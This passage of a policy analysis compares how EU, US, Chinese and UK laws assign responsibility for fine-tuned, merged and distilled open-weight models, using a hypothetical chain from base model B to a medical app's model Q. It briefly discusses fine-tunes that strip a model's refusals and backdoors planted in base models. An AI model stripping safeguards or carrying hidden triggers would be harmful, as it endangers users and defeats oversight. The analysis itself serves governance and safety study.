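Recalling an open-weight model would work only in part, since a recall can't reach the copies people already have. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream firms, and the Act gives them the right to lodge a reasoned complaint against a model's provider. The firm selling Q could complain if company A failed to supply documentation it owed the firm, but it couldn't use a complaint to find out what the hobbyists did to the model.

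## How do other laws divide responsibility for a modified model?

Other laws assign responsibility for a modified model using criteria largely unrelated to the EU's one-third test, such as the model's purpose or its base model's country of origin. The same model can therefore have several responsible parties in one place and none in another. For example, the firm selling Q could owe compensation to a patient in Paris, need to file with regulators in China, and have no duties under California's frontier model law.

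### Computing power in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). B, at 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, is about 140 times too small to be covered.

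For larger models, it matters whose computation counts. The Act defines a frontier developer as a person who trained such a model and used, or intends to use, that much computing power to do so. Read literally, a company has to count its own later work on its own model, but a stranger who fine-tunes the model doesn't inherit the original total:

| Original training | Further training | Who has duties under SB 53 |
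|---|---|---|
| Company X, 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Company X, 3 × 10²⁵ | X, because its total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Company X, 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Company Y, 3 × 10²⁵ | Probably nobody |
| Company X, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | A hobbyist, 10¹⁸ | X, for the model it released |

The two models that each took 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total could be identical, yet only the one that X finished itself has a responsible developer. Likewise, Cursor would be covered only if it used more than 10²⁶ FLOP of its own to train Composer 2, however much Moonshot had used on Kimi K2.5.

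Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes catastrophic risk as including contributing to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. One bad answer from Q about a dose is far outside the law's scope.

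An earlier California law, AB 2013, is more likely to affect the hobbyist who made F. It requires developers to publish documentation about their training data whenever they make a generative AI system, or a "substantial modification" to one, available to Californians, according to the California Legislature's digest of *SB 53*. The law counts fine-tuning that materially changes a system's performance, and it applies to free releases. The hobbyist should therefore probably publish a summary of the medical questions. The law doesn't require the hobbyist to name I or to test whether F still refuses harmful requests.

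### SB 1047, the bill that covered derivatives

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below either threshold, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that the fine-tuned copy did not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. The original developer would have had the same duty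 for merged and quantised copies, regardless of compute, because the bill also counted copies with modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning" as derivatives.

For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, SB 1047's threshold would have been close to the European Commission's, at 30% of the original compute instead of a third. The two diverge for larger models. If the original took 10²⁷ FLOP, the Commission's threshold rises to 3.3 × 10²⁶, while SB 1047's would have stayed at 3 × 10²⁵.

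SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that the actions of their models' derivatives, and any resulting critical harm, could be reliably attributed to those derivatives. It did not specify a method. Its shutdown requirement would have covered only derivatives that the developer still controlled, so a developer of open weights would not have had to switch off copies on other people's computers.

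In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 has a similar size threshold but no equivalent of SB 1047's rule on derivatives. California law currently does not explicitly require the developer of a frontier model to prevent others from removing its refusals.

### Distillation in New York

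New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally treated some models distilled from frontier models as frontier models themselves. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended Act dropped that provision and a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, leaving California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

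The original text would have applied to few of the student models on Hugging Face. It covered a student only if its own training cost more than $5 million in computing and its developer had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. If each of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's 800,000 training examples had 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take a single H100 chip about four days by the Commission's method of counting, at a cost of hundreds of dollars.

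The rule would have mattered for a large company that trained a major model on a rival's answers, as Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing. New York would have had to prove which model had supplied the answers. Statistical tests produce too many false positives to support a legal finding, so regulators would have depended on access logs and the developer's own records.

The amendment avoids that problem, but it also lets a capable student model fall outside the law if training it was cheap. The amended Act also limits its heaviest duties to developers with revenue above $500 million, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as a narrowing.

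### Filed models in China

China regulates the service that people use, whoever made the model behind it. A company must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. It submits a safety assessment to the regulator's provincial office, which tests the service and passes the application to the national office.

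According to a guide from the Guangzhou city government, an application that directly calls a model with a completed filing only needs to register and doesn't have to submit a safety assessment. Changing the model's weights, including by fine-tuning, generally requires a full filing, according to Sabio's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed filing and 435 applications had registered by the end of 2025.

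If the firm offered Q to the public in China, it would therefore probably need a full filing even if company A had filed I. The hobbyists probably wouldn't need one, because the rules define a provider as someone who offers a service through an interface, and uploading a file may not count as offering a service that way.

It is now less clear whether a company in China can build on an unfiled model. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, required anyone using a third party's foundation model to choose a filed one. In *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, Geopolitechs called this a ban on unregistered American open models and warned that it would hurt the many Chinese start-ups using Llama 2.

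The national standard that followed omits that sentence. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since November 2025, requires a provider to publish summary information about the models it uses, but disclosing which foundation model a service uses is optional in the assessment. Regulators may still ask about the base model during filing, and the easier registration route requires using a filed base model.

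The standard tests the finished service instead of relying on its parent's results:

- At least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 or more test questions must be free of 31 listed risks.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of the questions it should answer.
- The provider must reassess the model after important updates and inspect it regularly for backdoors.

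A fine-tune that had lost its refusals should fail the second test. No EU or California rule would require the maker of F to run that test. But these tests mostly measure content, and 17 of the 31 risks concern political and illegal content or discrimination. A model could pass and still give useful help with a cyberattack. The backdoor inspection is also likely to miss a trigger that nobody has discovered.

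The registration route gives companies a reason to hide modifications, because they can skip the assessment by claiming to use a filed model unchanged. A regulator could check whether a downloaded copy has been changed by comparing its hashes with those of the filed version.

### Defective products in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data caused by a defective product, without proving that anyone was careless. It explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive therefore gives the patient a direct claim, which a model licence does not.

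Suppose the firm builds Q into a paid app, the app recommends a dangerous dose, and a patient in Paris is injured. The patient's possible claims are as follows:

- **The firm:** It is the manufacturer of the app and is liable if the app is defective.
- **Company A:** Its model is a component of the app. A is liable if the component was itself defective and made the app defective, provided A supplied the model commercially.
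- **A business that modified the model:** If a company instead of a hobbyist had made F, that company could count as a manufacturer because it substantially modified a product and then put it on the market.
- **The hobbyists:** They are probably exempt, because they shared free and open-source software outside any commercial activity.

The exemption protects the hobbyists but not the firm. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer who builds free software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software, even when its author is not. So if the flaw came from the merge, the firm would have to pay for someone else's mistake and could not recover the money from anyone.

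Whether company A is exempt is less clear. A might give model I away but earn money from hosting it, and a court would have to decide whether the free release was part of that business. A licence such as Llama 4's, which restricts who may use the model, also might not count as free and open-source.

#### When a modification is substantial

Where product safety rules define a substantial modification, the directive adopts their definition. Otherwise, a change is substantial only if it meets two conditions. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or raise the level of risk.

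Training a general chat model to answer medical questions could meet both, especially if it weakened the model's refusals. But if company A's risk assessment had considered medical fine-tuning, the modifier could argue that the change was not substantial, which would leave more of the responsibility with A. There is no compute threshold, so even a small fine-tune could count as substantial.

A modifier has a defence if the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This makes sense for someone who fits new brakes to a car with a faulty airbag. A language model has no such separate parts, so courts will have to decide whether behaviour that the modification did not change counts as an unaffected part.

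Company A has a different defence, that the defect probably did not exist when it released I. To support this, A would have to find the step that introduced the dangerous answer, which requires copies of all five models and a reliable record of how they are related.

#### Who needs the record

The patient doesn't need to trace the model. A court can order the firm to disclose evidence and can presume that the app was defective if the firm refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

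When several businesses are liable for the same harm, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can then seek a share from the others. The firm therefore can't make A contribute unless it can show that Q descends from I. A contract can't remove the patient's claim, so the disclaimer of warranties in an MIT licence would be no defence against it. But a small software company can get a business customer to agree not to seek repayment from it.

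### Tools made for abusive images

Laws against tools for making abusive images apply to the harmful derivative itself, so the prosecutor doesn't have to identify its base model. An EU ban on putting such tools on the market or using them took effect on 2 December 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, from the European Audiovisual Observatory, describes the ban as covering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to banned practices.

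The political agreement in May also covered systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). That could affect a general image generator even if its developer never intended this use. Someone who removes a model's safety measures and offers the result as an app would have put the unsafe system on the market.

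The EU ban may have a gap, because it applies to AI "systems", and under the Act's recitals a model alone is not a system. The ban clearly covers a website that undresses people in photographs, but it may not cover an adapter uploaded to a hub as a bare file, even though anyone can load that file into free software within minutes.

The United Kingdom's law is broader. Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply "a thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images. This covers making or supplying an adapter for that use, as well as fine-tuning a model for it. The developer of an ordinary image generator would not normally commit the offence, because it did not make the model for that use.

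Purpose can be hard to prove, though. Many of the image-model variants that the Oxford researchers counted imitated a particular person but were not limited to sexual images. A user can combine one of these with an adapter trained on nudity, and neither file alone is necessarily a generator of intimate images of that person. The user who combines them would be easier to prosecute than whoever made either file.

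A separate British offence covers child sexual abuse image generators. A July 2026 copy of section 72, *Child sexual abuse image-generators* (2026), shows that it was not yet in force. Such a law can obstruct safety testing, since a tester may have to possess an illegal model to examine it. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says ministers will be able to let approved organisations hold these models for purposes such as testing what they can do.

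### Chinese models in US federal contracts

Two US congressional committee chairs have proposed restricting models by country of origin, but the proposal is not law. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House homeland security committee, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee on China, began an investigation in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). Their report, published on 20 November, recommends barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

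A ban that covered only models published by Chinese companies would be easy to write but would miss most of what worries the committees. Cursor's Composer 2 is an American product with a Chinese base. In July, CNBC reported, in a story reposted on Slashdot, that SpaceX, a large federal contractor, was buying Cursor for $60 billion. A contractor could therefore be using a Chinese-derived model every day without dealing with a Chinese company.

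Covering derivatives requires a definition of Chinese origin, and three models from earlier sections show how much depends on it:

| Model | Origin of the starting weights | Later training | Barred if the rule follows weights? | Barred if the rule follows the latest developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Chinese | By an American company | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | American | By a Chinese company | No | Yes |
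| Inkling | American | By an American company, partly on Kimi's answers | No | No |

A rule based only on where the starting weights came from would allow the DeepSeek model, even though a Chinese company did the last training and could have planted a backdoor. A rule that barred any model with Chinese starting weights or a later Chinese developer would catch both that model and Composer 2. It would bar Inkling only if it also covered teacher models. On distillation, the chairs worry mainly about Chinese models distilled from American ones. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* reports their concern that such models could reach US customers without the original safeguards.

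Any of these rules would need proof of lineage across the whole chain. Contractors couldn't rely on model cards, which often leave out the parent, and they couldn't test the weights of products they can't download, such as Composer 2. The government would have to require a signed declaration from each supplier. That could work better than a hub's optional field, because a contractor who knowingly makes a false claim to the US government can owe three times the damages under the False Claims Act. But a supplier who didn't know about a model's Chinese ancestor would still pass the model on without declaring it.

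### Who is responsible, and what has to be proved

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Responsible party | Is proof of lineage needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP used by one developer | That developer | Only to add up a developer's work on its own earlier models |
| California, AB 2013 | Release or substantial modification of a generative AI system | Whoever releases or modifies it | No |
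| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Fine-tuning above or below 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The modifier above the line, the original developer below it | Yes, to connect a copy to its original |
| New York, RAISE Act, earlier text | Distillation from a frontier model | A large developer of the student | Yes, of the teacher |
| New York, RAISE Act, final text | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | The frontier developer, with most duties on large companies | No proof of distillation |
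| China, filing rules | Offering the public a service | The service provider | To use the easier route for unmodified filed models |
| EU, product liability | Harm from a defective product | The seller's manufacturer, and commercial component makers or modifiers | Not for the victim, but usually for businesses that want to shift the cost |
| EU and UK, abusive image tools | What the tool makes or is for | Whoever makes, supplies or uses it, depending on the law | No |
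| US House chairs' proposal | Chinese origin | The federal contractor | Yes, for the whole chain |

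## How far upstream should responsibility and safety testing go?

Laws differ on who answers for a modified model, and the people who advise lawmakers disagree too. Some advisers would make the upstream developer answer for whatever others predictably do with its model. Others would put the duty on the modifier, on the hub that distributes the files, or on all of them in proportion to what each knows and controls. Open weights make the choice hard because Company A knows the most about model I but loses control of it once it is released, while the people who control F, M and Q know much less about them.

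### The upstream developer can test before release

Supporters of SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, took this view furthest. An earlier version of the bill counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model, according to an analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Developer liability came up again at the end of September 2026. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that several US senators from both parties wanted makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when the models are misused.

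The best argument for this view is that only Company A can check I for dangerous knowledge before strangers have the model. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explains that a developer who publishes weights can no longer withdraw access or moderate use. A also knows how it trained the model and usually has more money than anyone downstream.

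Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, argue that it is easier to enforce duties on a few large developers than on the thousands who modify their models. They would require upstream developers to work out which modifications could raise a model's risk to an unacceptable level and to add safeguards where feasible.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft voluntary guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, advises testers to fine-tune the model to bring out its full ability, and to allow for the gap if a real attacker would have more time or money than they did. It also suggests that developers consider leaving a "margin of safety", because people keep finding new ways to improve or misuse a model after its release.

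That margin may need to be large. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others that estimated how much extra training compute would have given the same gains as cheap improvements. Most improvements matched the effect of increasing training compute more than fivefold, and many more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A twentyfold gain would make B, trained with 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, perform like a model trained with 1.4 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. This is an upper estimate, since the gains were measured on particular benchmarks and developers now build many of these techniques into their own models.

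### Can a developer foresee a stranger's merge?

Company A could not have foreseen M. If I has 1,000 fine-tunes, people can merge them in 499,500 different pairs, and they can also vary the proportions or add a third parent. Williams and colleagues, who favour upstream duties, concede that developers are unlikely to predict every modification.

A may not need to test merges for dangerous capabilities. Worst-case testing, which OpenAI did for gpt-oss, measures how dangerous a model becomes when skilled people try to make it dangerous. Merging adds no new training, so M should contain little knowledge about pathogens beyond what was in model I and what the hobbyists added to F and G. But merging can combine skills in ways neither parent could, so the worst case A finds is only an approximate upper limit. It is still more useful than testing a few hundred sample merges.

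There is no similar ceiling for ordinary mistakes. If the hobbyist trained F on medical answers that contained wrong doses, no test of I could have revealed the problem. A can predict the damage that a kind of training tends to do, such as the loss of refusals after fine-tuning on general instructions, but not an individual error that came from a stranger's data. This supports requiring A to test for foreseeable kinds of damage and warn people about them, but not holding A responsible for every bad answer from Q.

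Incident reporting has a similar limit. The industry group Chamber of Progress, in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, objected that the bill would make developers report safety incidents in any derivative of their models. A could report a problem with Q only if somebody told A about it. Limiting the duty to incidents that A learns of would meet this objection, as long as A also had to give people a way to report them.

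### Does upstream liability deter open release?

Many open-source developers think that holding the makers of base models liable for downstream harm would discourage open releases. Howard (2024), who runs the AI lab Answer.AI, argues in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* that a model is like a word processor or a web browser, whose maker can't ensure that nobody uses it to do harm. He expects that if makers were liable, only big companies with legal teams could afford to build such tools. Brooks (2024), in *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, warned on behalf of the image-model company Stability AI that California's SB-1047 might suppress open releases. The magazine Reason predicted that developers would keep their models closed to avoid lawsuits.

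These predictions come from people with a stake or a settled view, and none comes with data. SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody could observe its results, and later events don't settle the question. Moonshot still published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, and Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 in August, a year after the EU's duties for model providers began, but those duties are much lighter than liability for other people's derivatives. Meta's decision to withhold Llama 4's multimodal models from people based in the EU shows that a developer will shut out a whole region, though not which law, if any, was the reason.

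The EU's revised product liability rules, which begin to apply in December 2026, will provide a better test. If commercial developers stop releasing weights in Europe over the next year or two but continue elsewhere, that would be the first real evidence that liability discourages open releases, as critics argue.

The word-processor comparison is only partly right. A word processor contributes nothing to the content of a ransom note, but a model can supply knowledge that its user lacks, and its developer can test for that knowledge in advance. The comparison is a better argument against requiring developers to guarantee outcomes. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) objected to such a requirement in a joint letter to the bill's author, asking what "reasonable assurance" meant and how a developer could name tests that would prove a derivative safe. The bill the legislature passed required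 reasonable care instead, which a developer can show by testing properly even if harm follows.

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that openness should not affect liability at all. Choi writes that treating open-source developers as a special case relies on the discredited legal theory that charities aren't liable for the harm they cause. People who give something away still have to take care. This is a good argument against a blanket exemption, but it leaves open how much care is reasonable. A court could expect far less of a hobbyist than of company A.

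### The modifier made the change

Howard would rather regulate how people use AI in high-risk areas such as healthcare than how they develop it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise places product liability on whoever deploys a modified model. The case for downstream responsibility is that the hobbyist chose the medical data, knows what F is for, and can compare F with I on the same prompts for very little money. If A had to answer for F, the hobbyist would have less reason to make that comparison. As Williams and colleagues point out, direct duties on downstream developers would also let a regulator act against a dangerous fine-tune instead of putting pressure on an upstream developer who can no longer change it.

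Anonymous modifiers are the obvious difficulty. *Policy or Community?* (2026) describes individuals who publish models without an employer or a contract with a technology company, and who may overlook what happens to their models afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that chains of modification often cross national borders. Someone who removes safeguards to commit fraud will not register with a regulator, and a well-meaning hobbyist may never hear of the register.

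Rules can still restrict an anonymous person's model without anyone having to find that person. A hub can refuse a model file if the uploader doesn't declare its parent model, and a law can forbid businesses to build medical products on untested models. These measures won't stop people from sharing files privately, but neither would a duty on the people who modify models.

Williams and colleagues suggest covering only a few modifiers, and offer a sketch of how to pick them:

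1. Is the original model already regulated? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier significantly alter its safeguards, either on purpose or knowingly? If so, the modifier is covered.
3. If not, did the modifier have other reasons to think the risk might have become unacceptable? Examples are a warning from the upstream developer, a large gain on tasks used in high-risk fields, or the use of a lot of compute.

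A covered modifier would have to register, and then show either that the change did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that new safeguards had dealt with that risk. Modifiers would be exempt if the upstream developer had shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards.

If the regime covered only models above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, the first question would exclude F, because B and I are far too small. The second question would cover someone who strips the refusals from a much larger model, however little compute it took. This improves on the European Commission's one-third test, which doesn't cover that person. The sketch is also stricter on compute. Williams and colleagues suggest starting at 10% of the threshold that defines which models are regulated, which in the EU would be 10²⁴ FLOP. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,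 the Commission's threshold is twenty times higher.

The word "knowingly" is a weakness because it gives modifiers a reason not to test. A modifier who never tests a fine-tune can truthfully deny knowing that it lost its refusals. The third question partly fixes this if upstream developers publish good warnings. Suppose company A's model card stated that fine-tuning on general instructions often weakens I's refusals, and described a short test. A modifier who ignored that would have had reason to suspect a problem. Upstream testing therefore supports the modifier's duties, because it determines what a modifier can fairly be expected to know.

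Critics of SB 1047 worried about the cost to small teams. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, warned that a state board could change the fine-tuning threshold and force small teams to hire auditors. The version that passed set a $10 million cost threshold, which would have exempted almost everyone on Hugging Face.

Williams and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that verified cases of modified models causing concrete harm were "surprisingly scarce", and recommended watching for more before regulating the people who modify models. That is still a fair description of the public record for text models, but it was already too cautious for image models, because the Internet Watch Foundation had found offenders sharing models fine-tuned on pictures of known victims in 2023.

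### The hub can require records and remove files

Most public derivatives pass through a few websites, known as model hubs. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) call these hubs a possible "regulatory access point" but find that neither the main rules for online platforms nor those for AI properly cover them.

Their opening case shows how unprepared hubs were. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned EleutherAI's open model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful 4chan forum. He let the resulting model, GPT-4chan, post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in a browser. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Three days later its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment inappropriate but suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added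 warnings and disabled the easy ways to run it. Staff eventually blocked all access, and one user objected that "a model is a tool".

EleutherAI could not have done this, and Kilcher chose not to. The hub could because it held the files, and it could act on one derivative without affecting GPT-J or the other models built from it.

Several authors would now go further and apply controls after a model is published. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, argues that the United States could enforce a ban on dangerous open models through hubs and cloud companies, because bad actors would need one or the other. The NTIA lists a similar power among its future options, although it concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks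 of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks controls can work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

How well this works depends on the size of the model. Q fits on a laptop, so its users don't need a cloud company, and they need a hub only once, to download it. When Civitai banned models of real people, users re-uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face. The NTIA notes that Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central owner. But the NTIA also expects that large or heavily used models will usually run in commercial data centres, where takedown requests have more effect. The opinion piece is therefore most convincing about the largest models, which are probably also the most dangerous.

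A small group of graphics processors could generate enough text to test every model uploaded to Hugging Face, leaving aside the time needed to load the files and the many models that don't produce text. The hub received an average of 27,311 new models a week in spring 2025. Sending each one 100 harmful requests, with answers of 300 tokens, would generate about 820 million tokens a week. Deciding what to do with the results would be harder. Researchers have good reasons to publish models that don't refuse harmful requests, and removing all of them would hinder safety work. Publishing each model's score on its page would warn the firm considering Q without the hub having to decide which models to remove.

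### What would compulsory lineage records cost?

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) examines the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a card, but only 75.2% had safety-specific fields and 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones, so user demand doesn't seem to produce good records. The paper also describes a "hidden heritage" problem, where people downstream can't tell whether a model's safety behaviour came from an undisclosed teacher model. It proposes a safety card that discloses parents, teachers, synthetic data and feedback from other models, and treats these as more important than benchmark scores.

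Small developers could reasonably object to the work. Chae and colleagues address the broader objection that compulsory notices, such as privacy policies, cost a lot and inform hardly anyone. They reply that readers of model cards, unlike most consumers, are technically capable. That is true of M's developer, but perhaps less true of a small firm buying its first model. A better reply is that people don't need to read most of a lineage record, because software can follow the links and alert the firm when a parent model turns out to be flawed.

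Some disclosures take much more work than others. Naming the parent takes one line, which training software often fills in, and the hub could compute the hashes itself. Describing the training data takes longer and may expose a hobbyist to complaints from copyright owners. Safety tests take longer still. A sensible rule would require everyone to give the parent's name and exact version, accept "none" or "unknown" as answers, and ask for more only when many people use the model. Chae and colleagues suggest similar tiers based on compute, benchmark performance or scale of deployment.

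A compulsory parent field helps more as the chain gets longer. At the recording rate that Chen and colleagues found, one complete route from Q back to B is on record about 22% of the time. If the field gave each step a 95% chance of being recorded, that would rise to about 81%. Some people would enter false answers, but the hub could catch many of them by comparing a model's weights with those of its declared parent. On this estimate, the benefit of the field far outweighs the effort of filling it in. The same can't be said of the full safety card, at least for hobbyists.

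Hubs could also stop warnings from getting lost. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes limits on use as voluntary metadata that somebody has to restate at every generation. If a hub copied a parent's limits and known flaws onto each child's page by default, this information would reach Q without any work from the people who made F and M.

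### Sharing duties according to knowledge and control

Few of these documents would make a single party responsible for everything. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face call safety a shared responsibility and want duties divided according to technical feasibility and the effect on end users. Their letter mentions developers and deployers but does not discuss what hubs should do, though Hugging Face is itself the largest hub. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a workshop with GitHub, also divides the work among the parties.

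*Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 post on software developer Dries Buytaert's blog, dri.es, argues that matching responsibility to control matters more for open models than for closed ones. With open weights, the organisations that train, host, fine-tune and build on a model each control something different, so it is harder to assign blame when harm occurs.

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, similarly complains that lawmakers too often assume one company controls everything downstream. Slater reports that open-source developers won changes to recent California proposals without abandoning the safety goals. More than 250 organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter in summer 2026 asking for targeted measures against real risks instead of sweeping restrictions.

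Control also determines when a party has to act. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the provider of a closed model can detect misuse of its fine-tuning service and cut the customer off. An open-weight developer can do neither, so it owes more before release, because it has given up the chance to correct mistakes afterwards.

The AI Safety Institute's draft gives the most detailed division of duties. Under the draft, initial developers measure and reduce the risk of misuse before release. Hosting platforms adopt terms that discourage misuse, and monitor and report it. People who adapt a model start from the developer's information and manage the risks of their own use. But the draft covers only deliberate misuse, which excludes a wrong dose from Q, and only models with at least tens of billions of weights, which excludes B. The NTIA gives a good reason to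 distrust that cut-off, since Llama 3 with eight billion weights beat Llama 2 with 70 billion on a number of benchmarks.

Sharing responsibility can also mean that nobody does the safety testing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes how attribution and accountability weaken each time somebody modifies and re-uploads a model. If several parties share a duty to "ensure safety", each can assume that another has done it. A shared scheme therefore has to assign each test to one named party, and name somebody to compensate the victim when the tests miss a problem or nobody ran them.

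### The example chain

Here is one way to do that for the example chain. It goes beyond what current law requires.

| Model | Who tests what | Who keeps which record | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Company A tests for dangerous knowledge, including after hostile fine-tuning | A publishes signed hashes, known flaws and training compute | A, for flaws already in B, such as a backdoor it should have found |
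| I | A tests refusals, then repeats the test after short fine-tunes on ordinary data | A names the exact version of B and lists changes that call for a new test | A, for flaws in I and for dangers it should have warned about |
| F | The hobbyist compares refusals in F and I, and checks a sample of medical answers | The hobbyist names the exact version of I and the source of the data | The hobbyist, if reckless or deliberate; otherwise whoever sells a product built on F |
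| M | Its maker compares refusals in M with those in F and G | Its maker lists both parents, their versions and the proportions | Its maker, on the same terms as the hobbyist |
| Q | Its maker runs a short check against M; the firm tests Q thoroughly inside its medical app | Its maker names M's version and the settings; the firm keeps a list of the whole chain | The firm, to the patient |

G's maker would have the same duties as F's. The hub would require the parent field, check it against the weights where it can, copy warnings down the chain, and remove files that break the law or its own rules once it knows about them.

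Company A's work on B need not be expensive. The AI Safety Institute suggests starting with cheap automated tests and moving to costly ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. For a model with eight billion weights, the cheap tests may be enough. The hobbyist's check takes an afternoon. The firm has the most to do, because it alone knows that patients will rely on the answers, and it earns money from those answers.

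Suppose Q recommends a dangerous dose and a patient is hurt. The firm compensates the patient first, without waiting to find out who caused the error. If the firm then traces the wrong dose to F and the hobbyist's bad data, it probably still bears the loss, because it chose a free model from a stranger and could have tested it on medical questions. If the hobbyist had advertised F as safe for clinical use while knowing that the data was unreliable, Choi's argument would apply and the hobbyist should pay something too, but may not have the money.

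If the problem is instead a backdoor in B, the hobbyists and the firm have done nothing wrong, because they could not have found it by ordinary testing. Company A should answer for the backdoor if careful work would have kept it out. A also has to warn people, and only the hub can send that warning to the developers of every model that lists B as an ancestor.

Williams and colleagues point out that if only the original developer had duties, company A could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune model I on data that A is not allowed to use. They suggest placing responsibility on whoever has economic control over the work, which would treat A and its subsidiary as one party.

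### Where the positions part

The four positions agree about more of these cases than their supporters' language suggests. The table applies each of them to four failures.

| What goes wrong | Upstream position | Modifier position | Hub position | Shared position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A backdoor in B reaches Q | A | A, which made B | A, with the hub passing on the warning | A, with the hub passing on the warning |
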